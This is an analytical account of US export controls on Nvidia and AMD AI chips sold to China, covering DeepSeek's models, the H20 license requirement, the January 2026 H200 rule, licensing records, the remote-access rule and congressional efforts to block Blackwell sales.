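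In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long passage of text before it answers. OpenAI had released its first such model, o1, the previous September. Reasoning models shift computing work toward inference, which the H20 does well. Inference had also become part of training, because developers improve a reasoning model by having it generate many attempts at problems, which is inference, and then adjusting its parameters to favor the attempts that succeeded. This weakened the case for leaving the H20 unrestricted because it was a poor training chip.

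According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, some observers concluded from DeepSeek that the export controls had failed, while others concluded that the controls needed to cover inference chips like the H20.

Allen blames the 2022 rule. According to his government sources, its drafters expected Chinese customers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, and thought that designing anything better for China would take years. They did not know that Nvidia could modify finished chips. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its processors so that it can switch off defective parts, and it made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s to slow their links. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it released the revised rule. Estevez publicly admitted that "we had the parameter wrong" and added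 that almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor.

If H800s helped DeepSeek, H20s could help another Chinese developer. H20s compute 6.7 times more slowly than H800s, so training V3 on them would take about 18.7 million GPU-hours at the same efficiency. The 30,000 H20s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer could do that in 26 days. Clusters lose some speed as they grow, but even at half the efficiency the training would take less than two months.

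The opposing argument is that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, argued on commercial grounds that Washington was speeding up China's rise, because controls send Chinese companies the buyers whom American firms can't reliably serve and encourage those companies to replace American suppliers.

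V3's design partly supports Zhang. To get more out of each chip, DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of their code at a lower level than CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming software, which few developers had attempted. Allen replies that American labs not subject to the controls were also pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had done so before any controls existed. He also cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bans helped him, though he had an interest in seeing them lifted.

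V3 shows that a skilled team could train a leading model on about two thousand H800s, so the 2022 rule had not denied China that ability. It doesn't test the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek used a chip that Nvidia had sold before that rule took effect. It also doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s, or with nothing better than V100s, which is mostly what the dispute is about. Both sides could be partly right, since Chinese engineers may have learned valuable methods because of the shortages and still ended up with weaker models than they would otherwise have had.

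### The license requirement

Chinese orders for the H20 jumped after DeepSeek's releases. In the first three months of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips, probably more than Nvidia had sold in all of China during 2024. Feng and Allyn describe the buyers as stockpiling before an expected ban. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had jointly called for controls on the chip.

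NPR's unnamed sources said that new limits were ready by early April, but that the White House put them on hold after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. One source said that Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centers. NPR published the story on 9 April. That day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed the following week, so any hold was very short.

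The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It mentioned neither TPP nor performance density, the two measures Nvidia had designed the H20 around. BIS had never used memory bandwidth as a test. The wording also set a new threshold at the H20's own specifications, and a slightly slower chip might fall below it.

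The government said it required the license because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. BIS had restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers since October 2022, and it defines the term broadly. A system qualifies if it can perform 200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit in about 15,000 cubic feet. To stay within the limit, the three buyers would have had to divide their 1.3 million chips among almost 500 separate clusters. The calculation uses the H20's speed on a shortened 32-bit format; on full 32-bit numbers, it would take about 4,500 chips. Either number is a tiny fraction of the order, so the government had good grounds for concern, and Raimondo's department could have cited the same grounds in 2024.

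The government imposed the requirement 494 days after Raimondo promised to act "the very next day". It notified Nvidia directly, as it had for the A100 and H100 in 2022, and published no rule. Raimondo could have used this quick method all along. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department confirmed the requirement also applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and to equivalent chips.

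Nvidia first estimated its losses at $5.5 billion. In May Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter, so it had not delivered most of the $16 billion in orders. In July the government agreed to let sales resume.

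## Resumed sales, the H200 and the argument over selling to China, July 2025 to December 2026

### The H20 returns

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the U.S. government had assured it that licenses would be granted (Nextgov, *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, 2025). The license requirement, then three months old, stayed in force.

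Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, said the decision was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, minerals used in magnets and electronics. He also called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said it was in America's interest for Chinese companies to keep using American technology, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). The administration considered the security risk minimal because Nvidia had already sold the chip widely in China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' December 2025 briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, China specialist Rush Doshi disputed the link to rare earths, saying Beijing had made clear that it never asked for the H20. Both accounts could be true if Washington offered the chip unprompted to improve the mood of the talks.

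President Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, less than the 20 percent he had first wanted, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the White House press secretary said that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality, according to Quartz. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected to "putting a price on our security concerns". His objection is hard to answer, because a fee doesn't change what a chip can do in China and so would not remove any threat the H20 posed to US security. Without such a threat, the government had no security reason to require a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?", Fortune (2025) reported.

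### Beijing's response and two more designs

The Chinese government was less keen on the H20 than Chinese companies had been. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's revenue from the chip was about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

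Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip below the limits, the RTX Pro 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory instead of the H20's much faster kind. Press reports put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 gigabytes a second and said the April restrictions had set a limit of 1,400, though Nvidia's public description of those restrictions had not mentioned the figure. If the reports were right, Nvidia had a chip just below the new bandwidth limit within months. In September Chinese regulators reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop ordering the chip.

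Nvidia also proposed the B30A, based on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. It reportedly had about half the computing power of the best Blackwell chip, which put it far above the license thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it only with Washington's permission. *Trump's Nvidia China deal raises security concerns* (General, 2025) reported that Trump signaled in August 2025 that he might allow a reduced Blackwell chip. He then decided against sending Blackwell chips to China and chose the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not weakened.

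### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same 814 mm² die and computing speed, so its TPP is also about 15,800. It reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, a fifth faster than the H20. Lutnick had defended the H20 in July on the grounds that it was weak and that China already had a large number of them. Neither point applied to the H200, which Nvidia had never been able to sell there without a license.

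Advocates and critics quoted various multiples to show how far the H200 exceeded the old limits. The answer depends on the threshold.

| Limit on data-center chips | TPP | H200's TPP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 rule: license at any density | 4,800 | 3.3 |
| 2023 rule: advance notice at low density (the H20's limit) | 2,400 | 6.6 |
| 2023 rule: license at a density of 5.92 or more | 1,600 | 9.9 |
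| 2026 rule: ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 0.75 |

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the H200 was "nine times higher than export controls" without naming the threshold. The closest match is the 1,600 TPP threshold, which applies to the H200 because of its high performance density. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the better-known threshold of 4,800. He also called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China. That fits a comparison with the H20, but not with Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has about a third of the H200's TPP.

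The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out Trump's decision with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule kept the license thresholds but changed how officials judge applications. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS had again set a limit to fit an existing chip, this time to open the way for its export. AMD's published speed for the MI325X gives it a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 percent under the ceiling.

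To qualify, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The total TPP of a given chip model sent to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep military users from reaching the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass AI models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States. Because most of these chips are made in Taiwan, they must first enter the country for testing. A new tariff with the same performance thresholds let the government collect its 25 percent at that point (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*,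 2026).

Two of the conditions affect redesigned chips. The rule covers only models that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and the exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. The cap is half of a model's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China. Nvidia would gain nothing by designing a weaker chip for China that was still above the thresholds, because only a product with American customers could qualify for the easier review. It still had an incentive to design chips that fell below the thresholds.

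### Approvals and shipments

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its powers under the export control law to publish licensing records. Companies had requested 3.4 million chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications for H200s and MI325Xs (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026), about a quarter of the number requested. The buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000).

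If every approved chip had been an H200, their combined arithmetic speed would have matched that of about 5.9 million H20s, roughly six times what Nvidia probably sold in China under Raimondo. Any AMD chips in the total would raise the figure, because the MI325X is faster than the H200 on this measure.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the same committee on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" of the chips and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Entries in the committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite its approvals, and that its earlier "limited shipments"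 had been legal.

The committee stressed that the Pentagon lists all four of those buyers as companies linked to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, which somewhat weakens this criticism. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to make some sales. BIS replied that the January rule imposed significant security conditions and that it had regularly told Congress about approvals and rejections.

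### Dependence or denial

The main argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On this view, developers who use Nvidia chips go on writing software for them, and Huawei loses the revenue it needs to catch up. Huang argued that the controls had driven Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wanted as much of the world as possible to adopt American technology.

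Opponents reply that computing power is the input China finds hardest to make. Matthew Pottinger and Liza Tobin, security officials in Trump's first term, called China's restricted access to American-designed chips "America's clearest advantage in the AI race". McGuire argued that China was level with or ahead of the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which made hardware the main American lead. Senator Elissa Slotkin argued in a letter published by her office (2025) that each exported chip narrows the gap between the two countries' military forces.

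The dependence argument holds only if Huawei has enough good chips to take Nvidia's place. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and found that Huawei would not have a chip as capable as the H200 until 2028, and that Huawei's next chip would be weaker than its current one. Huawei was also short of manufacturing capacity and could sell every chip it made, so H200 sales would take little revenue from it and would mostly add to China's supply. However, McGuire compared single chips, and Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking many more of them together. Huang's argument is also stronger in the long term, because a guaranteed market gives Huawei money and a reason to expand, and developers who have had to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips may not switch back.

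Beijing's behavior is a bigger problem for the case for selling. According to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the H200. Dependence can't develop if the Chinese government stops companies from buying. Jessica Brandt, another of the Council's experts, said that neither selling nor renting chips would end China's drive to make its own, because Beijing had chosen that path for strategic reasons. Her colleague Michael Horowitz went further and argued that hopes of driving out Chinese producers through exports had failed in every other product category for decades. His claim is too sweeping to test, but the H20's poor sales after July 2025 support Brandt's.

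They are also awkward for the critics' argument that computing power is scarce in China, because the Chinese government was turning away a great deal of it. One explanation is that the state and the companies want different things. Chinese companies had rushed to order H20s in early 2025, when they were free to, and Nvidia and AMD would probably not have sought licenses for 3.4 million chips without interested customers. It was also easier for Beijing to refuse the chips because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

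The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't by itself measure what the export controls achieved. In December 2025 McGuire said Chinese models were "several months behind" and predicted that H200s would help them catch up. Few H200s reached China over the following year, so his prediction remains untested. A gap of months suggests that restricting chips had not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, but those developers also had older Nvidia chips and rented ones, and could learn from their competitors' published work.

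Two narrower arguments for the H200 decision look weak. Trump said that the sales would support American jobs. Doshi answered that the chips came from the same Taiwanese factories that supplied American customers, who would have bought the chips anyway, so each sale to China could mean one fewer to an American buyer. The supply conditions in the January rule address that concern, but they limit how much extra business the policy can bring. McGuire agreed with Sacks that American technology should spread, but he thought it should spread as American chips in American clouds running American models. Chips sold to Alibaba to run DeepSeek's models would help a Chinese cloud and Chinese models compete with American ones.

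The evidence favors the critics on the H200, since China could not make an equivalent and its companies wanted one. It offers much less support for the idea that a ban would hold China back for long. Brandt suggested renting chips to Chinese companies instead, because the owner can cut off access at any time and renegotiate at each renewal. By late 2026 Washington was moving to restrict rentals as well.

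### Chips in overseas data centers

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could use chips it was not allowed to import by renting time on them in a data center abroad, such as in Singapore or Malaysia. Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, in circumstances that drew attention to a company that rented out chips this way. The company, Megaspeed of Singapore, was an Nvidia customer that the US was investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict it. Days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

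The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) instead described the 90 days as the time between the announcement and the rule taking effect.

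The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Computing power is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s, at a TPP of 15,800 each, or about 5,070 H20s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a customer could rent little more than a third of that cluster before the requirement applied. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the license requirement by dividing the chips among several sites.

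Unlike the thresholds of 2022 and 2023, this one adds up the computing power that a data center provides to Chinese customers, so a customer can't avoid it by renting more chips that are each weaker. But the requirement depends on what a supplier knows about the data center's customers, which is harder to establish than the speed of a chip. BIS also added a broader license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

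### The defense bill

Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Many in Congress disagreed. Huang was back as chief executive by the end of the month, after Trump intervened. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that Huang's return had strengthened calls from both parties for tighter controls. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, urged Congress to act and accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

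The main proposal was the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks. Legislators had added it to the annual defense bill in July, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). On 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott's approval as the last one needed. The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and by Faisal's account it was aimed at the generation above the H200. Congress had not yet passed the package.

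Banks pressed his case at that month's Reagan National Defense Forum, where Raimondo had given her warning three years earlier. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes him as saying that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the "highest-end chips" to China. The forum's survey found that 57 percent supported strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed them. His figure was closer to the result of another question, on which 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI and 24 percent preferred letting American companies sell their technology abroad.
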